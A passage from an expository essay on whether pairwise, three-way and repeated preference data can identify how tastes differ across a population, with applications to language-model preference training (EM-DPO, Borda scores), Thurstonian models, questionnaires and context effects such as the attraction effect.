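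The formula also works under the weaker condition that no taste occurs in the population together with its exact opposite. The surpluses then add up to 100%, so they account for the whole population. In the summary example they add up to 20%. Pairwise answers leave the other 80% of the population undescribed, but we can at least calculate that share from them.

A known sign is credible for prices, waiting times and plain defects such as spelling mistakes. It would be hard to defend for the length, tone or caution of a chatbot's answers, features people disagree about. But one feature with an agreed sign is enough, so a rating study could create one, for instance by attaching a small payment or delay to each answer. The assumption can fail even for price if some buyers take a high price as evidence of quality. Gautier and Kitamura note that the assumption is testable. It implies that everyone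 would give the same answer to some question, perhaps one with an enormous price gap.

The other requirement, which is harder to meet, is that the features vary independently of people's weights and over the entire range from minus to plus infinity. This rules out yes-or-no features and any feature with a natural limit. Small errors in the choice probabilities can also produce large errors in the estimated density. Gautier and Kitamura smooth the estimate to control this, but smoothing removes fine detail.

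### What a third option adds

Bajari and colleagues avoid both the known sign and the unlimited range by using three options and the exact shape of the logit. Let one option have length d, for some small d, and give the others a length of zero. Expanding the choice probabilities in powers of d gives the following shares for that option:

- with two options, 1/2 + E[β]d/4 + 0·d² + …
- with three options, 1/3 + 2E[β]d/9 + E[β²]d²/27 + …

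E[β] is the average weight, and E[β²] is the average squared weight. With two options, an option's share starts at 1/2, the centre of the logistic curve, where the curve has no bend, so the squared term vanishes. With three options, the share starts at 1/3, where the curve bends upward. People whose weights make them like the option therefore add more to its share than people with the opposite weights subtract, and the size of this difference shows how strong the weights are.

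Higher powers of d identify higher moments in the same way, provided none of the known multipliers in the expansion is zero. With J other options, each multiplier is a polynomial in J, apart from factors that are never zero. The polynomial has whole-number coefficients, and the first and last are 1 or −1. Any whole-number root must divide the last coefficient, so the only possible positive one is J = 1, the pairwise case. Every moment is therefore identified when there are two or more other options.

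Chidambaram and colleagues restate the theorem for ratings of language models, with these conditions:

- each choice set has at least three options;
- people's weights are independent of the features they are shown;
- the features vary continuously in some region, however small, around the point where all options are alike;
- the moments of the weights do not grow too fast (the Carleman condition), so that they determine the distribution.

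Normal and exponential distributions meet the last condition, but the lognormal, a common choice for price weights, does not. *The random coefficients logit model is identified* (Fox, Kim and colleagues, 2011), the published version of the working paper, again claims that the features need to vary only locally.

Local variation is enough to identify the spread of tastes only with unlimited data. In the two populations of readers, a summary of length 0.5 shown with two of length 0 gets 40.8% of the choices in one population and 38.2% in the other. At length 0.1 the gap shrinks to about 0.12 percentage points, and estimating a share with a standard error of half that gap would take more than 600,000 answers. A researcher with limited data should therefore show people options that are clearly different.

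The theorem also depends more heavily on the logit than the pairwise result does. It requires everyone to have Gumbel noise of the same size, and values to be linear in features the researcher has measured. Chidambaram and colleagues acknowledge that going beyond linear rewards is an open question. These assumptions let the theorem avoid Fishburn's problem, because the same weights govern a person's choices among all options, so how someone chooses between a and b is informative about how they choose between c and d.

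### A test with simulated raters

Chidambaram and colleagues also built an algorithm, EM-DPO, for raters of several unknown types. It extends direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on people's comparisons without first fitting a separate model of their preferences. EM-DPO trains one language model per type and alternates between two steps. First it calculates how likely each rater is to belong to each type, by multiplying the type's estimated share by the probability that the type's model assigns to each of the rater's choices. Then it updates the shares and retrains every model, weighting each rater's answers by that likelihood.

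To compare pairwise with best-of-three answers, they simulated raters with three personalities, defined by weights on five traits. The first two, held by 30% of raters each, were exact opposites: (3, 0, 2, 0, −2.5) and (−3, 0, −2, 0, 2.5). The third, held by 40%, was (0, 2, 0, 2, 0). Raters chose which of two or three phrases, such as "act wild and crazy", suited them best. Each rater gave only one answer, so the answers were not linked. These are the accuracies in predicting each type's choices, using whichever trained model suited that type best:

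| Training method | First type | Its opposite | Third type |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 0.532 | 0.512 | 0.666 |
| EM-DPO, pairs | 0.515 | 0.550 | 0.651 |
| EM-DPO, best-of-three | 0.584 | 0.584 | 0.634 |
| Simple clustering, pairs | 0.544 | 0.547 | 0.584 |
| Simple clustering, best-of-three | 0.560 | 0.562 | 0.591 |
| True types known | 0.760 | 0.773 | 0.710 |

The pattern fits the theory. The pairwise answers of the two opposite types cancel out, so this population's answers look like those of a population in which 40% are the third type and 60% have no preference. EM-DPO trained on pairs does fairly well on the third type but little better than guessing on the other two.

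Best-of-three answers improved accuracy by seven and three percentage points on the two opposite types and lowered it by about two on the third. This is weak evidence for a practical benefit. If each accuracy was computed from the 256 evaluation examples listed in the settings, its standard error is about three points. Some of the gain may also come from having more data, since each best-of-three answer contains two pairwise preferences. EM-DPO remained far below the accuracy it could have reached with known types, which suggests that one answer per rater leaves much about raters' preferences unlearned even when the population is identifiable. The paper's statement that best-of-three EM-DPO was best on both measures is too strong, because the single model for everyone was more accurate on the third type.

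In a second experiment, each simulated rater answered 32 opinion-poll questions according to the distribution of answers in Britain, Indonesia, Mexico or Pakistan. The answers were linked but all pairwise, so the experiment does not test the value of a third option. EM-DPO was more accurate than a single model for Britain and Pakistan and less accurate for Indonesia and Mexico, with differences of one to three points.

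### Populations with a few types

Ternary preferences are mostly unnecessary when a population has a finite number of types, as the paper's algorithm assumes, even though its full title refers to "the necessity of ternary preferences". A few types will include two exact opposites only by coincidence or, as with the simulated personalities, by design. Without exact opposites, the surpluses add up to 100%, and pairwise answers identify the types and their shares, given the linear logit and enough variation in features. The impossibility applies when tastes are spread so widely that opposites occur throughout the population, as in any normal distribution. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes the result more carefully, saying that pairwise comparisons "can be insufficient" without additional structure.

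Pairs can also identify types when the options have no measured features. In a mixture of two Bradley-Terry models, each type has its own score for every option, and the researcher knows neither the scores nor the types' shares. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, prove that pairwise probabilities generically identify this model if there are at least five options. (Which type is called the first is arbitrary.)

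Counting unknowns shows why pairwise comparisons can identify a mixture of two types but not the correlated probit. With n options, each type has n − 1 free scores, and the share of the first type is one more unknown, for a total of 2n − 1. The number of pairs grows with the square of n and exceeds this total once n reaches 5. In the probit, each pair has its own difference variance, so the unknowns outnumber the pairs even as n grows.

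| Options | Pairwise probabilities | Unknowns, two types | Unknowns, three types | Unknowns, correlated probit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 7 | 11 | 8 |
| 5 | 10 | 9 | 14 | 13 |
| 10 | 45 | 19 | 29 | 53 |

Having enough equations doesn't guarantee a unique solution. The random-coefficient logit has as many pairwise equations as there are pairs of feature values, but the even part of the distribution drops out of all of them. Zhang and colleagues therefore had to rule out extra solutions for two Bradley-Terry types. They rewrote the equations as polynomials and proved that, under certain technical conditions, the number of solutions in one suitable example is the number in almost all cases. They then checked an example by computer, with scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for one type, 1, 8, 9, 3 and 2 for the other, and a share of 30% for the first. It had exactly two solutions,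 which differ only in the order of the types. Each further option's scores for the two types solve a set of linear equations, so the result extends to longer lists of options.

"Generically" means that the exceptions have measure zero, so a population drawn at random from any smooth distribution would have probability zero of being one. Exceptions still exist. For example, when the second type's scores are the first type's with the sign reversed, two different mixtures can fit the same pairs, as the 60–40 and 20–80 populations of readers show. *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) cites an explicit counterexample by Zhao and Xia (2019) to the stricter property of identification without exceptions.

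The exceptions matter in practice even though they have measure zero. People often have opposing preferences, so real populations may lie close to an exception more often than randomly drawn ones would. With finite data, a population close to an exception is almost as hard to identify as one exactly at it. Suppose five summaries have lengths one unit apart, half the readers have a weight of 1 on length, and the other half have a weight of −0.9. The longer summary then wins between 50.4% and 51.1% of the time in every pair. Estimating these rates with a standard error of half a point would take about 10,000 answers per pair, and even then they would be hard to distinguish from indifference.

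Identification results are stronger when people choose the best of three options or rank all the options than when they only compare pairs. Zhang and colleagues prove that best-of-three choices alone generically identify two logit types when there are at least four options in total. They also report that Chierichetti, Kumar and Tomkins had earlier proved identification from pairs and triples together for two types of equal size, and that Tang had done so for other known sizes. *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* reports two thresholds from Zhao, Piech and Xia on the number of types in a mixture of Plackett-Luce models that full rankings can identify. With ten options, rankings generically identify up to 24 types, but exceptions exist once there are six or more. With three options, exceptions exist even with two types, although the model has only five unknowns and there are five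 free ranking probabilities.

For pairs, the proof covers only two types, and the survey describes many other cases as open. The researcher also has to know the number of types, or at least an upper limit on it. Liang (2016), in *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data*, proposes adding types until the next one explains few further choices. In her invented restaurant example, diners follow one of two orderings, depending on the menu, and sometimes make mistakes. The best single ordering accounts for 47% of their choices, two account for 93%, and a third adds only 3%, which suggests two orderings plus error. But she also proves that most sets of orderings imply the same choices as some other set, so it is easier to find the number of types than their preferences.

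These results are also difficult to apply to language models. The Bradley-Terry result requires at least five fixed options and known win rates for every pair, but developers usually collect only one or a few comparisons per prompt, and the responses differ from prompt to prompt. Types can then be identified only through features shared by responses to different prompts, which again requires the assumptions about how those features affect value.

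### What a single score represents

Most developers fit one set of scores to everyone's pooled answers. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) adapts a result by Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell to show what these scores mean when people's tastes differ. With unlimited data, the scores rank responses by their normalised Borda count, which is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the response to a randomly chosen alternative. This is the ranking by total wins from the snack example, and it can differ from the ranking by average value.

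One of their examples has three equally common types of reader:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Value to type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Value to type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average value | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Wins against each of the others, averaged | 0.498 | 0.503 | 0.498 |

The medium summary has the lowest average value and the highest score. Types A and B strongly prefer their favourites, but a comparison counts as one win however strong the preference behind it. Type C's mild preference for medium, together with A's and B's mild preference for it over their least favourite, is enough to give it the highest score. The margin is small here, but if we double every value in the table, which makes everyone's choices more consistent, medium wins 59% of its comparisons and still has the lowest average.

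As with the snacks, the winner depends on which comparisons the researcher collects. In another of the paper's examples, three responses have average values of 4.5, 5 and 4 across two equally common types of people. The second response gets the highest fitted score when the third makes up 2% of the responses sampled for comparison, but the first gets the highest when the third makes up 4%.

Shirali and colleagues look for the same effects in a Pew survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They treat the four answers as the options and estimate each political group's values from its answers. The Borda count ranks the third answer first, although each group ranks it only second or third. The average value is highest for "not at all likely". A moderate change in how often each answer serves as an alternative also changes the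 Borda winner. The survey did not measure how strongly anyone felt, so the discrepancy between the Borda count and the average value is real only if the model they use to turn answer shares into values is right.

Shirali and colleagues conclude that no method can recover average values from the same anonymous pairs. A simple example shows why this is true for options without measured features. Suppose long and short summaries each win half their comparisons. This could happen if half the readers prefer long by 1 and half prefer short by 1, which gives an average difference of zero. It could also happen if 68% prefer long by 1 and 32% prefer short by 8, in which case short is better by about 1.8 on average.

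This conclusion changes when features are measured. Under the random-coefficient logit, pairs identify the average weights, which determine the average value of every option up to a common constant, but the single-score method doesn't recover these weights. In the population where 60% want long summaries and 40% want short ones, the average weight on length is 0.4. A single logit gives a weight of 0.31 when fitted to comparisons of long with medium summaries and 0.20 when fitted to comparisons of long with short ones, because strong preferences count for less the further apart the options are. Only comparisons of nearly identical summaries would bring the estimate close to 0.4.

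Even that average depends on the convention of measuring each rater's values in units of their own noise, as if the noise were equally large for everyone. If one rater chooses carefully and another hastily, the careful one will seem to have stronger preferences and will count for more in the average, even if both care equally about the result. The Borda count reduces this problem because no rater can contribute more than one win to a comparison, but that limit also removes most of the difference between a mild preference and a strong one.

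## Several answers from the same person

The proofs that pairwise comparisons cannot identify correlations all assume anonymous answers. Linked answers also show how often each combination of answers occurs, which is enough to separate Fishburn's matched and crossed populations. Suppose everyone answers both "a or b?" and "c or d?":

| Answers | Matched | Crossed |
|---|---|---|
| a and c | 50% | 0% |
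| a and d | 0% | 50% |
| b and c | 0% | 50% |
| b and d | 50% | 0% |

In both populations, people split evenly on each question. But the first answer perfectly predicts the second, in opposite ways in the two populations, so one person's answers to both questions are enough to tell which population they come from.

Linking each person's answers also keeps opposite tastes from cancelling out. The two populations of readers described earlier had identical pairwise choice rates, although one was divided between people who wanted long summaries and people who wanted short ones, and the other was mostly indifferent. Suppose each reader chooses between a long and a medium summary for two different articles. In the divided population, 79% pick the same length both times, compared with 56% in the mostly indifferent one. Reversing a reader's tastes reverses both answers, so it doesn't change whether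 they match. EM-DPO uses these links to infer a rater's type from several answers.

Under the correlated probit with equal means, the share of people who prefer both a to b and c to d is 1/4 + arcsin(r)/(2π), where r is the correlation between the two gaps in value. Each share corresponds to one value of r, so the researcher can calculate r from the share. In the bus example with ρ = 0.8, if each commuter compares the car with each bus in two separate questions, 42.8% choose the car both times, 42.8% choose the bus both times, and 14.4% choose the car once.

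If people's values stay the same throughout, each person's answers to all three pairs among three options give a ranking of those options. Pairwise answers linked by person then contain all the information that three-way choices do. They can also cover two pairs with no option in common, which three-way choices cannot. To fit a probit, the researcher needs only two answers from each person, as long as different people answer different combinations of questions.

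### Thurstone's model with linked answers

Psychologists often ask each respondent to judge every pair, a design they call multiple judgment. But in 2002, Tsai and Böckenholt wrote in *Two-level linear paired comparison models* that researchers had only recently noticed that such data also show how individuals differ.

In Thurstone's model, if a person's values are fixed, their answers can never form a cycle, such as a over b, b over c and c over a. Maydeu-Olivares points out in *Thurstonian covariance and correlation structures for multiple judgment paired comparison data* that the model therefore gives every cycle a probability of zero, which makes it implausible for this kind of data. In 1987, Yoshio Takane proposed adding a separate error to each comparison, so that i wins if X_i − X_j + e_ij is positive. The errors are normal with mean zero and variance ω_ij², and independent of the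 values and of one another.

Suppose three options have the same mean value, and the difference in value between any two of them has the same variance. If the error in each answer also has that variance, about 13% of people give cyclic answers, such as choosing A over B, B over C and C over A. That share would be zero without errors and 25% if everyone tossed a coin for each answer.

Tsai (2000), in *Remarks on the Identifiability of Thurstonian Ranking Models*, studied which covariance matrices imply the same rankings, and Tsai (2003), in *Remarks on the Identifiability of Thurstonian Paired Comparison Models Under Multiple Judgment*, did the same for people who judge every pair. Maydeu-Olivares and Böckenholt, in *Structural Equation Modeling of Paired-Comparison and Ranking Data*, give the resulting rule. Starting from a model with covariances Σ_ij and error variances ω_ij², a researcher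 can choose any positive number c and any numbers d_i that leave a valid covariance matrix, and replace

Σ_ij with cΣ_ij + d_i + d_j, and ω_ij² with cω_ij².

If the mean gaps are also multiplied by √c, the new model predicts the same answers. So linked answers identify the difference variances only relative to each other and to the error variances. Choices from larger sets also identify only the relative sizes of the difference variances.

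Maydeu-Olivares and Böckenholt illustrate this with 57 Spanish psychology students who ranked four career areas. The simplest model that fitted had uncorrelated values with equal variances. With c = 2 and suitable d_i, an equivalent model has variances between 1.6 and 3.2, and every pair of areas is correlated, one negatively and the rest positively. The data therefore cannot establish that career preferences are unrelated. But in both models, the variance of the difference between two areas' values is the same for every pair, so no pair are closer substitutes than any other.

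### How much a correlation depends on convention

Maydeu-Olivares and Hernández (2007), in *Identification and Small Sample Estimation of Thurstone's Unrestricted Model*, wanted estimates that people could read as ordinary correlations. With n options, the researcher must impose n + 2 constraints, as many as in Cherapanamjeri and colleagues' normalisation. Maydeu-Olivares and Hernández set every variance to 1, which turns Σ into a correlation matrix, and required the first option's correlations with the others to sum to 1.

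The last requirement is arbitrary. Without it, any correlation r can become 1 − c(1 − r), provided the researcher uses the same c for all of them and the matrix remains valid. They applied the model to 96 female students who had said, for each pair of six celebrities, whom they would rather talk to for an hour. The table shows three solutions that fit the answers equally well. They report the second and third, and the first follows from their formula:

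| Correlation between | c = 0.5 | c = 1 | c = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barbara Bush and Nancy Reagan | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Nancy Reagan and Hillary Clinton | 0.32 | −0.37 | −0.51 |
| Hillary Clinton and Jennifer Capriati | 0.22 | −0.56 | −0.72 |

Even the sign of a correlation can depend on c. Maydeu-Olivares and Hernández preferred the third solution because they believed that students who liked Clinton more would like Reagan less. They chose the c that made this correlation as negative as the model allows, so the resulting value of −0.51 can't count as evidence for their belief. Statistical significance can also depend on c. With c = 1, Clinton has no significant correlation with anyone, but with c = 1.1, her negative correlation with Capriati (a tennis player) is significant.

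The quantities 1 − r all change by the same factor from one solution to another, so their ratios stay the same and we can interpret them. In every solution, the gap between Reagan and Clinton varies about five times as much across students as the gap between Bush and Reagan.

In Maydeu-Olivares and Böckenholt's study, 294 Spanish students compared seven compact cars in all 21 pairs. A model with uncorrelated values did not fit, even when each car had its own variance. So if the values are normal, every equivalent version of a model that fits must include some correlation. The paper singles out the Citroën AX and the Peugeot 106 as more strongly associated than the AX and the Volkswagen Polo. The difference variances calculated from the estimates are 1.46 for the AX and the Peugeot, and 2 for the AX and the Polo. But the smallest is 1.21, for the AX and the Opel Corsa, which the paper doesn't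 mention. The largest is 3.69, for the Nissan Micra and the Seat Ibiza.

The error variance was 0.29 for every pair, much smaller than any of these, so most of the variation between students' answers came from preferences that persisted from one question to the next.

In simulations with seven options, Maydeu-Olivares found that 100 respondents were enough for accurate estimates when the error variances were equal, but about 1,000 were needed when each pair had its own error variance. With three options, separate error variances are not identified. Maydeu-Olivares and Hernández state a rule of n + 2 constraints for three or more options, but with three options those constraints leave seven unknowns, and the linked answers supply only six numbers (three pairwise percentages and three correlations).

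### Questionnaires that measure people

Researchers use forced-choice questionnaires to learn about the respondents, and the options are statements about them. *Item Response Modeling of Forced-Choice Questionnaires* (Brown and Maydeu-Olivares, 2011) gives the example of a block containing "I manage to relax easily" and "I am careful over detail". Respondents choose the statement that describes them better, or rank the statements if the block has more than two.

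The traditional scoring method awards points according to rank. Since every respondent hands out the same number of points, nobody can score above average on every trait. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares instead treat the value of a statement to a respondent as

mean + loading × trait + a part specific to the statement.

Each statement measures one trait, and its loading is the strength of that relationship. The traits are jointly normal. The same traits affect a person's answers in every block, so those answers are correlated across the questionnaire. With three or more statements per block, the researcher must set every trait's variance and one statement-specific variance in each block to 1. The answers then identify the loadings, the other statement-specific variances and the correlations between traits.

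Blocks of two require more constraints. The answers do not identify any of the specific variances, so Brown and Maydeu-Olivares set each to 0.5. If the questionnaire measures only two traits, the researcher must also fix the two loadings in the first pair, and the estimated trait correlation then depends on the values chosen.

The wording of the statements lets the model identify actual correlations between traits, even though Tsai's rule prevents this for options. If all statements were equally strong indicators and each described a high level of its trait, raising all of a person's traits by the same amount would change none of their answers. Nobody could then tell whether people who are high on one trait tend to be high on the others.

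A questionnaire can also pair a positively worded statement with a negatively worded one. Someone choosing between "I enjoy working with others" and "I struggle to organize my paperwork" is more likely to pick the first if they are sociable and also if they are organized. This choice depends on the sum of the two traits, whereas a choice between two positively worded statements depends on the difference between the traits. If the traits are positively correlated, the sum varies more than the difference, so people answer the mixed pairs more consistently.

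For example, suppose every loading has size 1, every specific variance is 0.5, and all pairs split evenly. If the two traits are uncorrelated, 73% of people answer two pairs of the same kind consistently, whether or not the wording is mixed. If the trait correlation is 0.5, 77% do so for mixed pairs and 67% for pairs with positive wording. A figure of 67% alone would also fit uncorrelated traits with weaker loadings.

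This identification depends on the assumption that a statement's value rises or falls steadily with a single trait. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares note that "My attention to detail is about average" would violate this assumption, because it appeals most to people in the middle of the trait's range.

### Lasting taste and passing mood

Linked pairs and three-way choices can imply different correlations for the same people. When someone ranks three options, their answer reflects both their lasting tastes and whatever affects them at that moment. If they answer two pairwise questions on different days, only their lasting tastes can make the answers correlated.

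Take three towns where the two buses are identical and commuters split evenly between the car and the bus. In the first town, the split comes entirely from lasting taste. In the third, it depends only on how much each commuter has to carry that day. In the second, lasting taste and the day's load contribute equally to the variance of the gap between the car and the buses. On any one day, a best-of-three question gives the car 50% and each bus 25% in all three towns. Now ask commuters to choose between the car and the blue bus on Monday, and between the car and the red bus on Tuesday:

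| Source of the split | Car both days | Bus both days | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting taste | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Equal parts of both | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| The day's load | 25% | 25% | 50% |

The two kinds of data agree only in the first town, where values don't change between questions. A researcher who assumed fixed values in the second town would wrongly conclude that the buses are no more alike than a bus and the car, because uncorrelated values of equal variance also produce the 33% figures. The researcher would then predict a best-of-three share of 1/3 for the car instead of 1/2.

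Takane's errors can represent the effect of carrying a heavy bag that day only if each pair has its own error variance, because the bag changes the gap between the car and a bus but not the gap between the buses. Maydeu-Olivares and his co-authors adopted equal error variances for both the celebrities and the cars, which rules out momentary influences that affect some options together.

Researchers need lasting correlations to predict what someone will want next month from what they chose today. Momentary correlations matter just as much as lasting ones for predicting which of three options people will pick in a single sitting. What counts as lasting depends on the time between questions. If respondents answer everything within ten minutes, a mood that lasts an hour looks the same as a permanent taste.

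### Disagreeing with others and with oneself

The models above separate lasting from momentary variation by assuming normal distributions. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) avoids that assumption by using two answers from the same person to the same question. It also allows for people who must choose even though they have no preference or can't compare the options.

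For a given question, they code a preference for the first option as +1, a preference for the second as −1, and anything else, such as a tie or a refusal, as 0. Each person has a stable type, which determines how likely each response is. Three numbers then describe the population:

- μ, the average response, which measures the overall direction of preference (elsewhere in this subject μ stands for the mean values);
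- τ, the variance between types in their average responses, which measures persistent disagreement;
- α, the share of responses that are 0.

Anonymous forced choices identify only μ, because the first option's share is (1 + μ)/2. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the other two numbers can take any non-negative values that satisfy

α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ².

If the first option gets 70% of the choices, μ is 0.4. The non-binary share α could then be anywhere from 0 to 0.6, and persistent disagreement τ could be anywhere from 0 to 0.84 − α.

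An even split is compatible with the widest range of explanations. It could come from a population in which everyone wavers between the options (τ = 0, α = 0), from two equal groups with firm and opposite preferences (τ = 1, α = 0), or from people who have no preference and toss a coin (τ = 0, α = 1). All three produce the same anonymous data, but an AI developer might want to average out the noise in the first case, personalise the system in the second and ask a better question in the third.

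Repeating the question identifies τ. Given a person's type, the two answers are independent, so any covariance between them across the population must come from differences between types. That covariance is exactly τ. Saravanan and colleagues also express this through two rates of disagreement:

D_diff − D_same = τ/2,

where D_diff is the probability that two different people give different answers, and D_same is the probability that one person gives different answers on two occasions. With a 70–30 split, D_diff is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42%. If people contradict themselves 22% of the time, τ is 2 × (0.42 − 0.22) = 0.40. About 400 repeated pairs of answers would estimate this with a standard error of roughly 0.04, if μ is already known precisely.

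Repeats also narrow the range for α but do not identify it. A person who tosses a coin both times contradicts themselves half the time, so α can be at most twice D_same, or 44% in this example. The researcher has to let people abstain and count how many do to identify α. An abstention option identifies μ and α but not τ, so identifying all three requires both repeats and abstentions.

Saravanan and colleagues tested these results only on synthetic data generated from their own model. They simulated populations with matching anonymous answers in which the right response was to average, personalise or ask further. A rule based on the anonymous answers alone did little better than chance. Combining 512 anonymous answers per question with up to 64 repeats and 64 answers with an abstention option reliably identified all three cases. The simulations confirm that the algebra works at feasible sample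 sizes, but they do not show that people behave as the model assumes. The formal guarantee would require far more data, about 9,000 repeats and 36,000 anonymous answers for a single question with the same thresholds and a 5% chance of error.

The same reasoning applies to one person's answers to different questions, though Saravanan and colleagues do not pursue this. If the answers to two questions are independent given the person's type, the covariance between the answers equals the covariance between the types' average responses. Dividing it by the square root of the product of the two τs gives the correlation between lasting preferences, without assuming normal distributions. Psychologists use a similar correction for unreliable tests.

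In the second town, the covariance between the Monday and Tuesday answers is 1/3. If the researcher instead asked about the car and the blue bus on both days, a third of commuters would still switch, so τ is also 1/3. The correlation is therefore 1. People are as likely to change their minds when the bus stays blue as when it becomes red, so the colour makes no difference to them.

This calculation can go wrong when people remember their earlier answers. Suppose nobody has a lasting preference, and everyone picks the first option with probability 0.7. Two answers from the same person should then differ 42% of the time, as often as answers from two different people. If half the respondents remember their first answer and repeat it, the same person's answers differ only 21% of the time, and the formula gives a τ of 0.42 when the true value is zero.

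The other main assumption is that people without a preference choose as if tossing a fair coin each time. If they instead always pick the option on the left, and the options stay in the same places, they will give the same answer every time. The formula will then count their habit as a lasting preference, and even μ will be wrong.

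## What respondents must do for the results to hold

A habit of picking the option on the left can pass for a lasting taste when researchers repeat a question. Comparing pairs with triples carries similar risks. The subtraction that turns pairwise and best-of-three probabilities into ranking probabilities is correct only if:

- people draw their values from the same distribution whether they see two options or three;
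- each answer names the option with the highest value;
- people who rank options take as much care over the lower places as over the first;
- they answer truthfully;
- the people who answer one question resemble the people who answer the others;
- every ranking is common enough to turn up in the sample.

### Similarity, attraction and compromise

Context effects can violate the first of these assumptions, but the similarity effect, one of the three best known, does not. In this effect, a new option takes most of its choices from the option it resembles, as the red bus does from the blue one. A correlated random utility model produces this pattern without any change in people's values.

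The attraction effect, by contrast, occurs when adding a decoy makes an existing option more popular. Suppose travellers split evenly between a fast flight, which takes two hours and costs £150, and a cheap one, which takes five hours and costs £90. The airline then adds a decoy that takes two hours and costs £170. It is no quicker than the fast flight and costs more, but it is quicker than the cheap flight. An attraction effect would raise the fast flight's share, so that the shares become, say, 55% for the fast flight, 43% for the cheap one and 2% for the decoy.

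In a random utility model, adding the decoy cannot raise the fast flight's share from 50% to 55%, because anyone who ranks the fast flight first of the three also prefers it to the cheap one. Regularity is the property that adding an option never raises the share of an existing one. When it is violated here, the subtraction rule gives the impossible result that 50% − 55% = −5% of travellers rank the decoy first, the fast flight second and the cheap flight last.

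If the shares were 50%, 47% and 3%, the fast flight would gain only relative to the cheap one, and a random utility model could fit these shares. Castillo, who studied both kinds of result in one experiment, notes that researchers have used the name "attraction effect" both for violations of regularity and for violations of the weak axiom of stochastic revealed preference.

In the compromise effect, an option gains when a new one makes it the middle choice. For example, a £12 wine might do better against an £8 wine once a £30 wine joins the list. If the £12 wine's share rises outright, this violates regularity. If it rises only relative to the £8 wine's share, a model with correlated preferences can fit the data, but only if the £30 wine draws its buyers mainly from people who would otherwise have bought the £8 wine. That is an odd pattern of taste, so a researcher who finds it should suspect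 a context effect.

### How a small context effect becomes a correlation

Context effects can bias inferred correlations even when they are far too small to violate regularity. Suppose three options have equal means, equal variances and no correlation. Every pair splits evenly, and each option should get a third of the best-of-three choices. Now suppose that seeing all three together raises option 1's share by three percentage points and lowers the other two shares equally. A researcher who applies the share formula from the bus example will conclude that the values of options 2 and 3 have a correlation of about 0.31.

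| Change in option 1's share | Share | Apparent correlation between options 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| −3 points | 30.3% | −0.34 |
| +1 point | 34.3% | 0.11 |
| +3 points | 36.3% | 0.31 |
| +5 points | 38.3% | 0.49 |
| +10 points | 43.3% | 0.83 |

With about 2,200 best-of-three answers, the standard error is one percentage point for the share and about 0.10 for the correlation. The false correlation of 0.31 would therefore look statistically significant, and more answers would only make it look more certain. It would also affect the choice of a menu. With variances of 1, a menu of options 2 and 3 is worth 0.56 more than one option alone, but the gain estimated from the fitted model would be 0.47.

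Checking for regularity would not detect this error, because 36.3% is far below the 50% that option 1 gets in each pair. It therefore matters whether context effects of a few percentage points are common.

### Testing random utility on every subset

Few experiments have collected the data for a full test. McCausland, Davis-Stober and colleagues (2020), in *Testing the Random Utility Hypothesis Directly*, asked 141 people to choose from each of the 26 possible sets of two or more lotteries from a list of five. Each person chose six times from each set, for a total of 156 choices, with 40 other choices mixed in to make the repeated sets harder to remember. Participants received $10 and played one of their chosen lotteries for real money. The psychologist Amos Tversky had designed the lotteries in 1969 to induce cyclic preferences, so this was a fairly hard test of random utility.

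For each person, the researchers compared a model that satisfies all the Block-Marschak inequalities with one that allows any choice probabilities. They used a Bayes factor, the number by which the data multiply the odds of the first model against the second.

| Bayes factor | Participants |
|---|---|
| More than 2.7 to 1 in favour of random utility | 22 |
| In favour, but by less than 2.7 to 1 | 93 |
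| Against, but by less than 2.7 to 1 | 17 |
| Between 2.7 and 20 to 1 against | 5 |
| More than 50 to 1 against | 4 |

The evidence about any one person is weak, partly because 49 free probabilities must be estimated from only 156 choices. Random utility had a prior probability of about 6% under the unrestricted model, so even perfect agreement could not yield a Bayes factor above about 17 in its favor, whereas the evidence against it has no such limit. Across all respondents, the data strongly support the claim that most people satisfy random utility but some do not. McCausland and colleagues put the plausible proportion who satisfy it at 80% to 96%.

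If every individual satisfies random utility, the population does too, so this result is encouraging for pooled answers as well. But none of the five lotteries dominated another, so the sets contained no decoys, and six choices per set are too few to reveal a shift of three points. The experiment shows that large violations are uncommon for these lotteries, but not whether there are small ones of the size that would create false correlations.

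### How robust the attraction effect is

McCausland and colleagues cite a 2006 review by Rieskamp and others that called the attraction effect "highly robust". Later studies found that it depends heavily on how the options are described. In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) report 19 studies in which people could see or experience the products' qualities, or learn about them without numbers. Together, these studies gave no evidence of the effect. In further experiments, the researchers changed only how they presented the products' attributes, and the effect appeared only when they gave the attributes as numbers.

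*More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect* (2014) describes 91 attempts to produce the effect, across 23 kinds of product. Only 11 produced it reliably, fewer than one would expect from the sample sizes. Pictures and meaningful verbal descriptions made the effect much smaller.

An average can also hide differences between people. *Attraction to similar options* reports an experiment in which 38 participants chose the target over its competitor 52% of the time on average, but individual rates ranged from 38% to 68%. Only seven participants differed significantly from an even split, and two of those favoured the competitor. *Deviations of rational choice* uses an example with fruit to explain this kind of repulsion effect. Adding a small clementine to a choice between an orange and a candy bar may remind people that citrus is fresh and healthy, but if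 the clementine is starting to go mouldy, it may instead remind them that candy keeps well.

Each triple gives its own set of difference variances, so an attraction effect in one triple and a repulsion effect in another produce two errors instead of cancelling out when someone estimates correlations.

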